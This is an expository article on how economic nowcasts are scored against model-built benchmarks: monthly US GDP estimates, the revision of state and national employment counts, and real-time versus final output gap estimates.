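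The United States has no official monthly GDP series, so Jung used estimates by Koop and co-authors as the benchmark. XGBoost came closest to them over 1992–2019, with a mean absolute error of 1.17 points of annualised growth against 1.27 for the MLP. On quarterly growth in a held-out test period, however, the MLP explained 83% of the variation and XGBoost only 17%. The periods differ, and the quarterly test included the pandemic, so the benchmark is not the only reason the ranking changed. But the monthly comparison only shows which model agrees best with the Koop estimates, which themselves come from a model.

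### The Chicago Fed's series and recession dates

Brave, Butters and Kelley (2019), in *A New “Big Data” Index of U.S. Economic Activity*, built a monthly GDP series for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago from quarterly GDP growth and 500 monthly series. They split GDP growth into a slow trend, a business cycle that drives most of the monthly series, and an irregular remainder. A factor model with 500 series would normally have over 1,000 parameters. They first condensed the series into a single common component, chosen for its relation to GDP growth, which left fewer than ten parameters to estimate by maximum likelihood.

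According to its *Brave-Butters-Kelley Indexes (BBKI)* (2022) page, the Chicago Fed stopped producing the series after July 2022. The Indiana Business Research Center has since taken it over and scheduled two releases for December 2026. The model now uses 490 monthly series, according to FRED, the St. Louis Fed's database.

Because there is no official monthly GDP, Brave and colleagues tested their model against the recession dates set by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). Their score is the probability that a series is lower in a randomly chosen recession month than in a randomly chosen expansion month, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The cyclical part of monthly GDP growth scored 0.99, but total growth scored 0.86 because the trend and the irregular part contain almost no information about recessions.

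Recession dates are a weak check on monthly GDP. The committee chooses the months from a range of monthly indicators, and many of these are probably among the 500. The dates also don't measure how fast output grew in any month, and they may not match the movements of GDP at all. Barrett's series peaks in June 2008, six months after the NBER's date for the start of that recession, and his 95% interval for the peak begins in May. A nowcast of steadily falling output from January 2008 would therefore agree with the recession dates but not with Barrett's series.

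### Two official measures of the same output

Barrett's standard errors leave out a larger uncertainty. He estimated the monthly path of GDP as BEA measures it from spending. BEA also measures GDP by adding up wages, profits, rents and other incomes, since all spending on final output is also somebody's income. The two totals should be equal, but they differ because BEA compiles them from what it calls "largely independent" source data (Philadelphia Fed, *General Notes*, 2025).

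The gap between the income and spending sides can matter most around turning points. In the third quarter of 2007, just before the recession, the income side shrank at an annual rate of 3% while the spending side grew by more than 2% (Koop, McIntyre and colleagues, 2022, *Reconciled Estimates of Monthly GDP in the US*). That 5-point gap in annual rates is about 1.25% of GDP in a single quarter, roughly eight times Barrett's standard error for a month in that decade. In the last quarter of 2020, the income side grew by about 15% and the spending side by 4%.

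An evaluator could simply average the two measures, as BEA itself decided to do in 2015. Diebold (2015), in *New GDP Series from BEA*, objected that equal weights are a special case and usually not the best choice. Diebold had co-designed a rival measure, GDPplus, which the Philadelphia Fed has published since November 2013. GDPplus treats both official measures as imperfect readings of a "true" GDP growth rate G that nobody observes:

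spending side = G + error,

income side = G + error.

The model also assumes that true growth is persistent, so this quarter's rate depends partly on last quarter's. It then estimates G with a Kalman smoother.

### Why the data cannot supply the weights

How much weight each measure should get depends on how closely it moves with true growth, which nobody can observe. If the measures' errors are noise, a more volatile measure probably contains more error and should get less weight. If they are news, it contains more information about the economy and should get more.

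A simplified example with invented variances shows how much this matters. Suppose the spending side has a variance of 10, the income side a variance of 12, and the covariance between them is 8. If the errors are independent noise, the two measures move together only because both contain G, so G has a variance of 8, and each measure's covariance with G is also 8. If each measure is instead the best possible estimate from its own source data, its covariance with G equals its own variance, 10 or 12. The observed variances and the covariance are identical in the two cases. The best weights, applied to each measure's distance from average growth, are

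| Errors | Weight on spending side | Weight on income side | Estimated growth, Q3 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.57 | 0.29 | +0.7% |
| News | 0.43 | 0.71 | −1.7% |

The last column uses average growth of 3%, spending-side growth of 2% and income-side growth of −3%. Under noise the estimate is 3 − 0.57 × 1 − 0.29 × 6 = 0.7%, and under news it is 3 − 0.43 × 1 − 0.71 × 6 = −1.7%. A nowcast of 1% for that quarter would be close to the noise estimate but would have the wrong sign under news.

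The example also shows why estimates of true GDP can fall outside the range of the two official measures. If both measures are 4 points below average, the noise weights, which add up to 0.86, give an estimate of true growth 3.4 points below average. The news weights add up to 1.14 and give an estimate 4.6 points below average.

The persistence of growth supplies only some of the information the GDPplus model needs, so the Philadelphia Fed also assumes that the variance of true growth is 80% of the variance of spending-side growth. Stark (2014), in *Real-Time Performance of GDPplus and Alternative Model-Based Measures of GDP*, writes that there is "no unique way" to estimate the common signal and compares GDPplus with three alternatives. The first assumes that the errors in the two GDP figures are unrelated to each other and to true growth. The second lets the two errors be correlated. The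 third adds the unemployment rate, assuming that its error is unrelated to those in the GDP figures. Over 60-quarter windows, the correlations between the resulting series were well above 0.7, but the series could still disagree about individual quarters.

Stark's two most direct checks don't require a true GDP series. All four estimates were more closely correlated with employment growth than spending-side GDP was. In real-time tests on data from 2005 to 2014, the three models without unemployment predicted the next quarter's spending-side growth with an RMSE 2 to 10% lower than a standard model of that series, though most of the gains were too uncertain to rule out chance. These results suggest that the income side contains useful information, but they don't show that 80% is the right ratio.

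### Koop and co-authors: a range instead of a number

Koop and colleagues extended the GDPplus approach to monthly data. Their main model contains the two official measures, true GDP, unemployment and other monthly series, including consumption, industrial production, hours worked and share prices. The official measures enter once a quarter, through the five-month formula. True GDP has no observations, even quarterly ones, so the model estimates it entirely from its assumed relations to the other variables.

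They replace the fixed 80% ratio with a range, allowing the variance of true growth to be from 0.55 to 1.15 times the variance of each official measure. A ratio above 1 implies that the official measure misses some real movements, which is a sign of news. They also assume that errors in unemployment are unrelated to errors in GDP, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics gets unemployment from household surveys while BEA relies on business surveys.

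Koop and colleagues estimated the ratios with Bayesian methods. The estimates differed from the priors, so the data were informative. In their quarterly models, the probability that the spending-side ratio was above 1 was close to zero, which points to noise. For the income side, the probability was almost 5% in the simplest quarterly model and over 10% after they added unemployment. The best-fitting monthly models gave stronger evidence of news on the income side. But estimates on more recent data showed a larger share of news on the spending side, so the question isn't settled.

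Seven versions of the monthly model, with different restrictions and indicators, produced similar paths for monthly GDP, although the balance of news and noise changed. The income side explained more of true GDP than the spending side did, accounting for up to two thirds of it. The similarity of the paths is reassuring for anyone using the series as a benchmark, but all seven versions assume that unemployment's errors are unrelated to GDP's, so the comparison doesn't test that assumption.

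The differences from GDPplus are larger. Stark's models showed the 2007–09 recession as less severe than BEA did, whereas Koop and colleagues' monthly estimates for the financial crisis are below both official measures. The assumptions may not be the only cause, because the two studies used different data vintages (2014 and 2021 respectively) and Stark's estimates are quarterly. For the second quarter of 2020, GDPplus first showed a fall of 26% and later one of 14%. BEA's estimates were falls of 38% and 40%, and Koop and colleagues' estimates were much closer to these. All are annual rates calculated with logarithms, which makes large falls look larger than in BEA's headline figures. A nowcast of a 35% fall would have missed the first GDPplus figure by 9 points and the later one by 21.

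Koop and colleagues had data up to early 2021 but ended their historical series in December 2019 to leave time for at least some revisions. The newest figures in the vintage they used, from June 2021, had been revised fewer times than the rest. The model does not account for the age of a figure, so it would have treated a first estimate for 2021 as if it were as reliable as a figure for 1995. For 2020 and 2021 they instead ran a real-time exercise, using the data available each month and a version of the model that includes BEA's first and second releases as separate series. The ranges around this version's first estimates were wider, especially near turning points.

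The historical series is therefore a benchmark of mostly mature figures, but it leaves out the pandemic and everything since. An evaluator cannot use it to score a model introduced in 2021.

### Sharing data with the nowcasts

Scoring monthly nowcasts against these series introduces circularity, because nowcasters use many of the same indicators. Brave and colleagues deliberately took series from the databases behind GDPNow and the New York Fed's nowcast. Barrett uses consumption, trade, inventories and housing starts, which are also common inputs to GDP nowcasts.

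A benchmark can rank nowcasts correctly even when it shares data with them. If the smoother's model is right, its estimate is the best possible given its data, and its error consists only of movements in output that the data do not reveal. That error is therefore uncorrelated with any nowcast made from those data alone, which by the proxy-error formula is enough for a correct ranking. But the benchmark makes all these nowcasts look too accurate, because it misses the same movements they do. A nowcast that uses other information, such as card payments, is at a disadvantage, because any movement it detects and the benchmark misses counts as an error.

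Suppose the benchmark's error in monthly growth has a variance of 0.07, the square of the 0.26% calculated above for the 2010s. One nowcast uses only the benchmark's indicators, and its difference from the benchmark has a variance of 0.03. Another uses card payments to capture half of what the benchmark misses, but has an unrelated error with a variance of 0.05.

| Nowcast | True MSE | Scored MSE |
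|---|---|---|
| Uses the benchmark's indicators | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Also uses card payments | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The card-payments nowcast is really the better one but scores more than twice as badly.

If the smoother's model is wrong, sharing indicators with the benchmark also distorts the ranking among nowcasts that use the same data. Suppose a storm stops builders from starting new houses in March while work continues on houses already under construction. Housing starts collapse, but housing investment hardly changes. A benchmark that relies on housing starts puts March output too low and, since the quarterly total is fixed, January and February too high. A nowcast that relies on starts in the same way repeats the March error and scores better than an accurate nowcast that ignores starts.

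Consumption is the part of the benchmark least vulnerable to circularity. BEA's monthly consumption figures are part of GDP by definition, so a nowcast that predicts them correctly deserves the credit. The problem mostly concerns the other 30% or so of spending, where the benchmark depends on indicators of varying quality. Evaluators can therefore get a cleaner, though partial, test by scoring nowcasts of monthly consumption alone against the published figures.

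The papers on these series did not score outside nowcasts against them. Jung's comparison with Koop and colleagues comes close, but Jung's estimates already included the quarter's published growth, which a nowcaster would not have known. Koop and colleagues compared their model's first estimates for each month of 2020 and 2021 with its later ones and found that the revisions were small compared with those to GDPplus. This measures how stable the model is, but a model that made the same error with an indicator every month would also have small revisions. Stark had GDPplus available but scored his growth forecasts against BEA's first three releases of spending-side GDP.

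An evaluator who uses a monthly benchmark can at least check whether the ranking of nowcasts depends on how the benchmark was built. Barrett's series uses only spending data, while the series by Koop and colleagues gives more weight to incomes, so the two have partly different errors. If one nowcast beats another against both series, the result is unlikely to be due to how either series treats income. However, both use monthly consumption data, so the comparison would not detect errors in those data, and it can only cover months up to December 2019.

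## US state employment: scoring against a later near-complete count

Evaluators can eventually score state employment nowcasts against a count of nearly every job, but no comparable measure exists for monthly GDP. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) first estimates state employment from a monthly survey of employers. It publishes the results about five weeks after the survey period, revises them a month later, and leaves them unchanged until its annual benchmark revision, usually in March. In that revision, it replaces most of them with counts from the unemployment insurance tax reports that nearly all employers file.

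State revisions are larger than national ones because the samples are smaller, with about 80,000 workplaces in California and 2,100 in Rhode Island. *Predicting Benchmarked US State Employment Data in Real Time* (Brave, Gascon and colleagues, 2019) reports an average revision to 12-month job growth of 0.6 percentage points for states and 0.2 points for the country. The latest state revision, described in *Revisions in State Establishment-based Employment Estimates Effective January 2026* (Lee and Todd, 2026), changed September 2025 employment by 0.9% on average. Changes ranged from −3.7% in Arkansas to +1.4% in Nevada, and 44 states were revised down.

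A revision can reverse the sign of a state's estimated job growth. In January 2016, the survey figures showed that Illinois had lost 3,000 jobs during 2015, but the March 2016 vintage showed a gain of 51,000.

### Which months are counts

The 51,000 was still an estimate, because the March 2016 revision used counts only up to September 2015. The count for December 2015 entered the series in March 2017. Each spring BLS adds counts up to the previous September, so a count replaces a state's September figure after about 5 months and its October figure after about 16.

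In its latest revision, published in April 2026, BLS replaced the figures for April 2024 to September 2025 with counts. For October to December 2025, it started from the September count and added the growth measured by the survey. It also added a model's estimate of jobs at firms too new to be in the sample, net of losses at firms that had closed. An evaluator who scores a December nowcast against that vintage is therefore still comparing it largely with the survey.

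National figures contain far fewer counts because BLS uses only the March count. It spreads the revision linearly over the preceding 11 months, so the figure k months after the previous March changes by k/12 of the total revision. For the nine months after the new March count, it adds survey growth and a new estimate for opening and closing firms, as it does for the states.

BLS's latest national benchmark revisions differ widely in size:

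- March 2024: −598,000 jobs, or −0.4%, according to Bernal and Khan, in *BLS Establishment Survey National Estimates Revised to Incorporate March 2024 Benchmarks*. Over the previous ten years the average size was 0.1%.
- March 2025: −862,000, or −0.5%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026). The preliminary estimate had been −911,000.
- March 2026: −79,000, or −0.1%, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026). The final figure is due in February 2027.

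The 2024 revision lowered job growth by the same amount, about 50,000 before seasonal adjustment, in each of the 12 months to March 2024. Decker (2026) notes in *Measuring Payroll Employment* that the national revision adds no significant new information about monthly fluctuations. The revision can still change how nowcasts rank. If one nowcast of monthly job growth is 20,000 higher on average than another, lowering the benchmark by 50,000 a month raises the higher nowcast's MSE, relative to the other's, by 2 × 50 × 20 = 2,000 in squared thousands of jobs, almost half the MSE of a nowcast with an RMSE of 65,000. But this change depends only on the nowcasts' average levels, so it is not evidence of which one got the timing of monthly fluctuations right.

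The revision published in February 2026 also cut job growth during 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, as Reuters (2026) reported. That growth is the difference between two December employment levels, both of which are estimates rather than counts. The December 2024 level is interpolated along a straight line between the March 2024 and March 2025 counts, and the December 2025 level adds survey growth to the March 2025 count.

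### Predicting the state counts

Brave and colleagues built a model that estimates the counted figure before it exists. Its first part describes the revision process. If E is the logarithm of employment as BLS will eventually count it, then

second release = E + B,

first release = E + B + R,

quarterly tax count = E + W.

B is the error that the benchmark revision will remove. It is persistent, so if the survey was too high in June, the model predicts that it will be too high in July. R is the change between the first and second releases, which the model treats as pure noise. W is the gap between the benchmarked series and the tax records. BLS publishes the tax records five to seven months after each quarter. The gap exists because the two series cover slightly different jobs, and in Illinois it averages about 2.2%.

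The second part is a factor model of monthly growth in E and in five other indicators. The five are the state's new claims for unemployment insurance, two national employment series, job growth in other states (with more weight on large and nearby ones), and an estimate that applies the state's share of each industry to national employment in that industry. A Kalman filter combines the two parts.

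For Illinois in January 2016, the model had benchmarked figures up to September 2014, tax counts up to June 2015, second releases up to November and a first release for December. As each source ran out, the next gained weight. The first release got no weight in the December estimate, because revisions between the first and second releases are often about as large as the monthly change in employment. December's growth came entirely from the factor model.

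Brave and colleagues ran a real-time test of their model on 164 vintages, from March 2005 to October 2018. Their target was 12-month growth as reported in the first vintage that contained a count for that month. They compared the model with the survey's first release, which amounts to predicting no revision, and with a method that the economists Berger and Phillips devised for Texas in 1993. That method extends the last benchmarked figure with growth from the tax counts and, when those run out, with growth from the survey. It is usually called an "early benchmark", although it is a nowcast of the benchmarked figure.

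The table shows how much lower each estimate's mean absolute error was than the first release's, in per cent, averaged over the 50 states. The last column is for one-month growth instead of 12-month growth.

| Estimate | 12-month growth, 2008–18 | 12-month growth, 2013–18 | One-month growth, 2008–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, weights from all past data | 14.0 | 16.0 | 30.4 |
| Weighted average, weights from last three years | 13.5 | 17.3 | 30.8 |
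| Full model | 10.7 | 9.7 | 26.0 |
| Berger-Phillips | 9.9 | 7.6 | 0 |
| Model without the factor part | −4.2 | 8.2 | 26.9 |

The full model's 10.7% reduction in error is the figure that Brave and colleagues report as "about 11%". For a state with 3 million jobs, the first release's average error of 0.56% is about 17,000 jobs, and the model reduces that error by about 1,800 jobs.

The weighted averages combine the first release, the Berger-Phillips estimate and three versions of the model, with weights based on each one's past accuracy in that state. Leaving out the three model versions cuts the gain from 14.0% to 8.6%, so the extra indicators help. But on its own, the full model is barely better than Berger-Phillips, which needs no statistical estimation.

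The results also depend on whether the target is 12-month or one-month growth. The version without the factor part is worse than the first release for 12-month growth but slightly better than the full model for one-month growth. Berger-Phillips does not improve one-month growth estimates because it copies the survey's growth in the latest months.

### Where the model wins and loses

The full model had smaller errors than the first release in 36 states and smaller errors than Berger-Phillips in 31. But its average lead over Berger-Phillips across all 50 states was almost exactly zero, so its losses must have been larger on average than its wins. Counting the alternative versions, some version of the model was the most accurate single estimate in 31 states, Berger-Phillips in 15 and the first release in four. The weighted average had smaller errors than the first release in 47 states.

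Four characteristics explain over 60% of the variation between states in how well the model did. It did better in large states, states with steady employment, states with large revisions, and states that usually grow or shrink with the country. It did especially badly in Michigan and Wyoming, whose employment is volatile and often departs from the national trend once the other characteristics are taken into account. The opposite was true of Maryland and Montana. National employment has a large weight in the factor model, so the model tends to treat a state's departure from the national trend as survey error. This is reasonable for most states but not for those with their own business cycles.

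The gains also depend on the time of year. For January to April, when no tax counts are available beyond those already in the benchmarked series, the full model's gain ranged from 2.6% to −3.2%. It was 24.5% for August and 21.5% for November. The tax counts later become most of the benchmark, so part of the gain comes from having some of the benchmark data early. Using the counts is legitimate in a real-time test, because they were already public when the estimates were made. But the results for January to April, or for one-month growth, better show how well a model estimates months that nobody has counted.

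Brave and colleagues found the average gains statistically significant, but their test may overstate the evidence. They clustered standard errors by state, which allows for related errors within a state over time but treats the states as independent. Revisions can move together across states, as in September 2025, when they were downward in 44 states.

### Private payroll data before and after a revision

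ADP processes payrolls for about a fifth of US private-sector workers, a sample roughly as large as the official survey's. In *Improving the Accuracy of Economic Measurement with Multiple Data Sources*, Cajner, Crane and colleagues (2022) built an employment index from ADP's records, weighting firms by size and industry to resemble the whole economy. They compared the index and the official survey with the March counts for ten years. The table shows the count minus each estimate, in thousands of private-sector jobs, so a negative number means the estimate was too high.

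| 12 months to March | ADP-based index | Official survey |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | −173 | −137 |
| 2009 | −451 | −933 |
| 2010 | 12 | −391 |
| 2011 | 709 | 229 |
| 2012 | 283 | 481 |
| 2013 | −230 | 340 |
| 2014 | −1,030 | 105 |
| 2015 | −853 | −259 |
| 2016 | −322 | −151 |
| 2017 | −623 | 136 |

The survey was closer to the later count in six years and the ADP-based index in four. The root mean square error was 0.36% of employment for the survey and 0.49% for the index. But the index was much better in 2009 and 2010, when the survey badly underestimated job losses, so a study that ended in 2010 would have found the index more accurate.

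The 2009 revision changed the index's measured error for 2008 from an overstatement of job losses to an understatement. By August 2008, the survey showed a loss of about 750,000 private-sector jobs and the index a loss of about 1.0 million. Compared with the official figures of the time, the index appeared to overstate the loss by about 250,000. The fully revised figure is a loss of 1.4 million, so the index understated the loss by about 400,000 and the survey by about 650,000.

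The 1.4 million is also an estimate. BLS spread the March 2009 revision of −933,000 evenly over the year, which put about five twelfths of it, or 390,000 jobs, in the months to August. If the survey's errors came later, in the winter, the true August loss was nearer 1.0 million, which is what the index showed. The survey would have been closer than the index only if the true loss was below 875,000. The index was therefore closer under either assumption, but this is a single episode, which Cajner and colleagues picked because it was the only recession in their data.

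For ordinary months, they argue that no "true" figure exists at the national level. Their model estimates hidden job growth much as GDPplus estimates hidden GDP growth, and it gives the survey and the index nearly equal weight (0.51 and 0.49). The smoothed estimate has a standard error of about 34,000 jobs, compared with 65,000 for the survey. An evaluator could score monthly nowcasts against this combined series, but nowcasts that use ADP data would share some of its errors.

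The revised official series can also favor nowcasts that use the survey, because both contain the survey's sampling error. The straight-line adjustment leaves monthly sampling errors in place, and Cajner and colleagues point out that a forecast with an RMSE below 65,000 would therefore be predicting those errors. One of their regressions has an RMSE of 58,000. It includes the survey's first release, which comes from largely the same sample as the final figure.

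ADP's published jobs report is a separate product from this index. ADP Research notes that ADP adjusts the report every year to the same tax counts that BLS uses, which partly explains its agreement with official data. The Richmond Fed's *Monthly Job Reports* (2026) found a correlation of 0.80 between monthly changes in the ADP and official series in 2022–25, but ADP's figure was within 10% of the official one in only about one month in six.

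The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia publishes quarterly employment estimates for every state, using a method like that of Berger and Phillips. For the second quarter of 2022 they added up to 10,500 new jobs, while the official figures showed more than a million, according to SAN's *Philadelphia Fed claims government overestimated job growth by +1 million*. The later benchmark revision supported little of that gap. It lowered March 2023 employment by only 187,000, and the straight-line rule assigned about 47,000 of that to the second quarter of 2022. The survey could still have been wrong about June 2022, because a shortfall that disappeared by the following March would not appear in the national revision. The Philadelphia Fed's *About the Early Benchmarks* also warns that the sum of its state estimates is not meant as an accurate measure of national employment.

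### Errors in the counts

The tax records cover about 97% of the jobs in the survey's scope. BLS builds the remaining 3% from other sources, including railroad pension records and a Census Bureau series that, Decker notes, arrives years late for many nonprofit organisations. BLS also revises the tax counts, four times for the first quarter of a year and three times for the second. March is generally thought to be among the most accurate months, which is one reason BLS uses it for the national series. The state series uses every month, including less reliable ones.

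BLS sometimes rejects part of the count. *New York Got Some Good News From That BLS Revision* (Fox, 2025) reports that BLS's preliminary figures in September 2025 added 109,600 jobs to New York's total for that March. BLS later found a large jump in taxi and limousine jobs in New York's tax records for that quarter and left the extra jobs out of the benchmark, pending research. For March 2022, it judged one care industry's records wrong and substituted its own estimate, which was 83,000 jobs higher.

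Arizona shows how such errors can distort a nowcast's score. State figures that BLS published in March 2025, which included counts up to September 2024, showed a loss of 53,900 jobs between March and August 2024. Hammond (2026), in *The Curious Case of Arizona Jobs*, writes that a fall of that size would generally be considered a recession. The April 2026 revision removed the loss and returned the series close to the original survey figures. Brave and colleagues score each month against the first vintage that includes counts for that month, so under their rule a nowcast of steady growth in mid-2024 would have looked badly wrong, though it would look about right against the April 2026 figures. A nowcast that used the tax counts would probably have repeated their error and scored well under the same rule.

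Seasonal adjustment may be part of the problem. Counts and survey figures have different seasonal patterns, so BLS adjusts them separately and joins them between September and October. The revised Arizona series shows job losses from March to autumn 2025, and Hammond asks whether the same weakness will appear every spring. Scoring 12-month growth, as Brave and colleagues do, removes a stable seasonal pattern but not an error that affects only one year.

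### What the delay costs

As of December 2026, the published state series has counts only through September 2025. State nowcasts for October 2025 and later cannot be scored against a count until March 2027, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics plans its next revision. That revision will also update April to September 2025 again, so scores for those months are provisional.

The counts arrive twelve months at a time, and the survey's errors within a batch usually have the same sign, so twelve monthly scores from one revision are closer to one independent observation than to twelve. The 164 vintages in Brave and colleagues' test cover fewer than 14 annual revisions, and Cajner and colleagues had only ten March counts. If a model's accuracy changed in 2024, its scores could be misleading for years before the evidence was clear.

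An evaluator can shorten the wait by using the tax counts directly. The Philadelphia Fed's *Early Benchmarks for All 50 States and the District of Columbia* (2026) appeared on 5 June with estimates up to December 2025, nine months before BLS is due to add its own December counts to the state series. The estimates differed significantly from the survey's figures for September to December in 10 states. An evaluator who scored nowcasts against them in June would have to check the results in March, particularly in states where BLS decides not to use some of the records.

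## The output gap and a daily activity index: targets that only a model defines

The output gap is the percentage by which output is above or below its sustainable or "potential" level. Central banks use it to judge whether demand is pushing inflation up or down. Tax records eventually show roughly how many jobs a state had, and BEA's quarterly total limits what monthly GDP can have been, but nobody can measure potential output. Evaluators therefore have to score a nowcast of the gap against another estimate, usually the one that the same method gives years later.

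### How later quarters change an old gap

The simplest method fits a straight line through past output and treats the line as potential. Suppose output in five successive quarters is 100, 101, 102, 103 and 102. The least-squares line rises by 0.6 a quarter and reaches 102.8 in the fifth, so output is 0.8 below potential. Two quarters later the forecaster refits the line through all seven points. The table shows how the fifth quarter's gap depends on output in the two added quarters.

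| Output in quarters 6 and 7 | Slope of the line | Potential in quarter 5 | Gap in quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 0.60 | 102.8 | −0.8 |
| 105 and 106 | 0.93 | 103.6 | −1.6 |
| 102 and 102 | 0.29 | 102.0 | 0.0 |
| 101 and 100 | 0.00 | 101.3 | +0.7 |

Output in the fifth quarter is 102 in every row. If output recovers afterwards, that quarter looks like a deeper slump than it did at the time, and if output keeps falling, it looks like a boom.

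### Four estimates of the same gap

In *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time* (2001, journal version 2002), Orphanides and van Norden measured this effect for the United States from 1966 to 1997, using eight methods. Three fit a fixed trend: a straight line, a quadratic curve, and a line that bends at the end of 1973, when growth slowed. They included the bend only in estimates made from 1977 onward, because a forecaster could hardly have justified it earlier. The fourth, the Hodrick-Prescott filter, lets the trend's slope change continuously but penalises those changes.

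The other four are unobserved-components models, which treat trend and gap as hidden series and estimate both with the Kalman filter. Watson's model assumes the trend's average growth rate is constant, while the Harvey-Clark model lets it drift. The Kuttner and Gerlach-Smets models extend these with an equation linking the gap to inflation.

Orphanides and van Norden calculated up to four estimates of each quarter's gap with each method, changing one ingredient at a time.

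| Estimate | Data vintage | Quarters used for the gap | Quarters used for the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The one available in that quarter | Up to that quarter | Up to that quarter |
| Quasi-real | Early 2000 | Up to that quarter | Up to that quarter |
| Quasi-final | Early 2000 | Up to that quarter | All |
| Final | Early 2000 | All | All |

The step from the real-time to the quasi-real estimate shows the effect of data revisions. The next step shows the effect of re-estimating the model's parameters, and the last shows the effect of adding later quarters with the parameters fixed. Only the unobserved-components models have a quasi-final estimate.

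In the table below, the total revision is the final estimate of the output gap minus the real-time estimate, in percentage points. The ratio is the root mean square of the total revision divided by the standard deviation of the final estimate.

| Method | Standard deviation of final gap | Root mean square revision | Ratio | Correlation of real-time and final | Opposite signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
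| Linear trend | 3.87 | 5.12 | 1.32 | 0.89 | 49% |
| Quadratic trend | 2.72 | 2.91 | 1.07 | 0.58 | 35% |
| Breaking trend | 2.58 | 1.78 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 22% |
| Hodrick-Prescott | 1.65 | 1.83 | 1.11 | 0.49 | 41% |
| Watson | 2.37 | 2.78 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 42% |
| Kuttner | 3.63 | 3.97 | 1.09 | 0.88 | 49% |
| Harvey-Clark | 2.17 | 1.82 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 34% |
| Gerlach-Smets | 1.95 | 2.17 | 1.11 | 0.75 | 41% |

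For six of the eight methods, the typical revision was larger than the typical gap. The linear trend had one of the highest correlations between real-time and final gaps, but it got the sign wrong about half the time. A constant error doesn't affect correlation, and the linear trend's real-time gap averaged −3.45% while its final gap averaged +1.30%. Growth was slowing over the period, so a line fitted mostly to the faster early years kept overestimating potential output. The errors were also badly timed for policymakers, because every method underestimated the gap around business-cycle peaks, and all but the breaking trend did so by at least 1.8 points on average.

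Revised data changed the estimated gap less than adding later quarters did. For the Hodrick-Prescott filter, the root mean square changes were 0.66 points from revised data and 1.60 points from later quarters. For the quadratic trend, they were 1.06 and 2.63. The table gives the split for the unobserved-components models. The parts do not add up to the total because they are root mean squares and can partly offset one another.

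| Model | Total | Revised data | Re-estimated parameters | Later quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson | 2.78 | 1.19 | 1.68 | 1.03 |
| Kuttner | 3.97 | 1.14 | 2.82 | 0.60 |
| Harvey-Clark | 1.82 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 1.44 |
| Gerlach-Smets | 2.17 | 2.05 | 2.09 | 1.02 |

Gerlach-Smets is the exception, because the effect of revised data is almost as large as the total revision. Its parameters were very unstable, so modest changes in the data may have shifted them a lot. For the other methods, most of the revision would have remained even if the first releases of GDP had been perfect.

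The last column of the table is misleading on its own. Kuttner's model is the most reliable of the four and Harvey-Clark the least when judged by later quarters with the parameters fixed, but Harvey-Clark is more reliable than Kuttner's model when judged by the total. Inflation data made Kuttner's estimates look steadier once the parameters were known, but a forecaster at the time had to estimate the model's extra parameters from a shorter sample.

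The final estimate is also uncertain. If it makes the best use of all the data, its error is uncorrelated with the revision, and

variance of the real-time error = variance of the revision + variance of the final error.

Orphanides and van Norden therefore treat the size of revisions as a lower bound on the error. For the Harvey-Clark model, the quasi-final gap has an average standard error of 2.32 points. Later quarters account for about 1.44 of that, which leaves √(2.32² − 1.44²), or roughly 1.8 points, for the final gap. The final gap itself has a standard deviation of only 2.17 points. The 95% intervals around the final gaps from this model and the Gerlach-Smets model include zero in virtually every quarter, so an evaluator who uses either series as a benchmark can seldom be confident that the economy was above or below potential.

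### When to call an estimate final

The Federal Reserve's staff estimate the gap before each policy meeting, combining models with judgement. Edge and Rudd reported in 2016 that these estimates had become much more reliable since the mid-1990s. They treated the vintage published about two years after the end of each period they studied as final. *The Federal Reserve's Output Gap* (Quast and Wolters, 2023) repeated the test with the December 2016 vintage. Each figure in the table is the standard deviation or root mean square of the revisions, divided by the standard deviation of the final gap. Only the root mean square includes any average bias in the revisions.

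| Period | Standard deviation, two-year vintage | Standard deviation, 2016 vintage | Root mean square, two-year vintage | Root mean square, 2016 vintage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–92 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| 1994–2006 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.92 |

With the two-year vintages, both measures fall significantly from the first period to the second. With the 2016 vintage, one rises and the other falls, neither significantly. With either benchmark, the staff's real-time gap was more than two points too low on average in the first period, and this bias was nearly gone in the second.

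Most of the difference comes from March 2012, when the staff lowered their estimate of potential output and so raised the gap for the years from 2001. In the worked example above, a weak stretch of output likewise makes the preceding quarters look stronger. Quast and Wolters attribute the Fed's late revisions to staff judgement, because most of the 11 statistical methods they tried did not produce such revisions.

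They think that revisions made just after a recession probably contain real learning, whereas changes to the distant past may come only from applying a new trend consistently. They therefore suggest scoring each quarter against the first vintage after the next recession that brought a substantial revision. This is reasonable but slow, since a nowcast for 2010 would have had no benchmark until after the 2020 recession. Their own update shows the problem with scoring sooner. For 2007–2014, the ratio based on the standard deviation was only 0.38 against the December 2016 vintage, but that vintage came just two years after the period ended, and the same short interval had made the estimates for 1994–2006 look better than they were.

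### A nowcast scored against its own model

Berger, Morley and Wong (2020), in *Nowcasting the Output Gap*, reported much better results. They used the Beveridge-Nelson decomposition, which defines the trend as a model's forecast of output in the distant future, minus normal growth between now and then. If the model forecasts that output will grow by a total of 2% more than normal over the coming years, output is now 2% below trend and the gap is −2%.

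Their model is a set of regressions linking quarterly GDP growth to nine monthly indicators, including the unemployment rate, consumer sentiment and the gap between the interest rates on riskier and safer corporate bonds. They estimated it on data for 1967–2019. When a monthly figure comes in, the model uses its forecast error to update its forecasts of the figures still missing, based on past correlations between such errors. The benchmark is the output gap that the same model calculates once all the quarter's data, including GDP, are in. The table shows how closely the nowcasts of the gap followed this benchmark and those of output growth followed actual growth.

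| Monthly data available | Correlation, output gap | Correlation, output growth |
|---|---|---|
| None for the quarter | 0.980 | 0.700 |
| First month | 0.994 | 0.794 |
| First two months | 0.999 | 0.822 |
| All three months | 1.000 | 0.837 |

The average error of the gap nowcast was 0.29 percentage points at the start of the quarter and fell below 0.1 after the second month's unemployment figure. Once all the monthly data were in, the GDP release itself added almost nothing.

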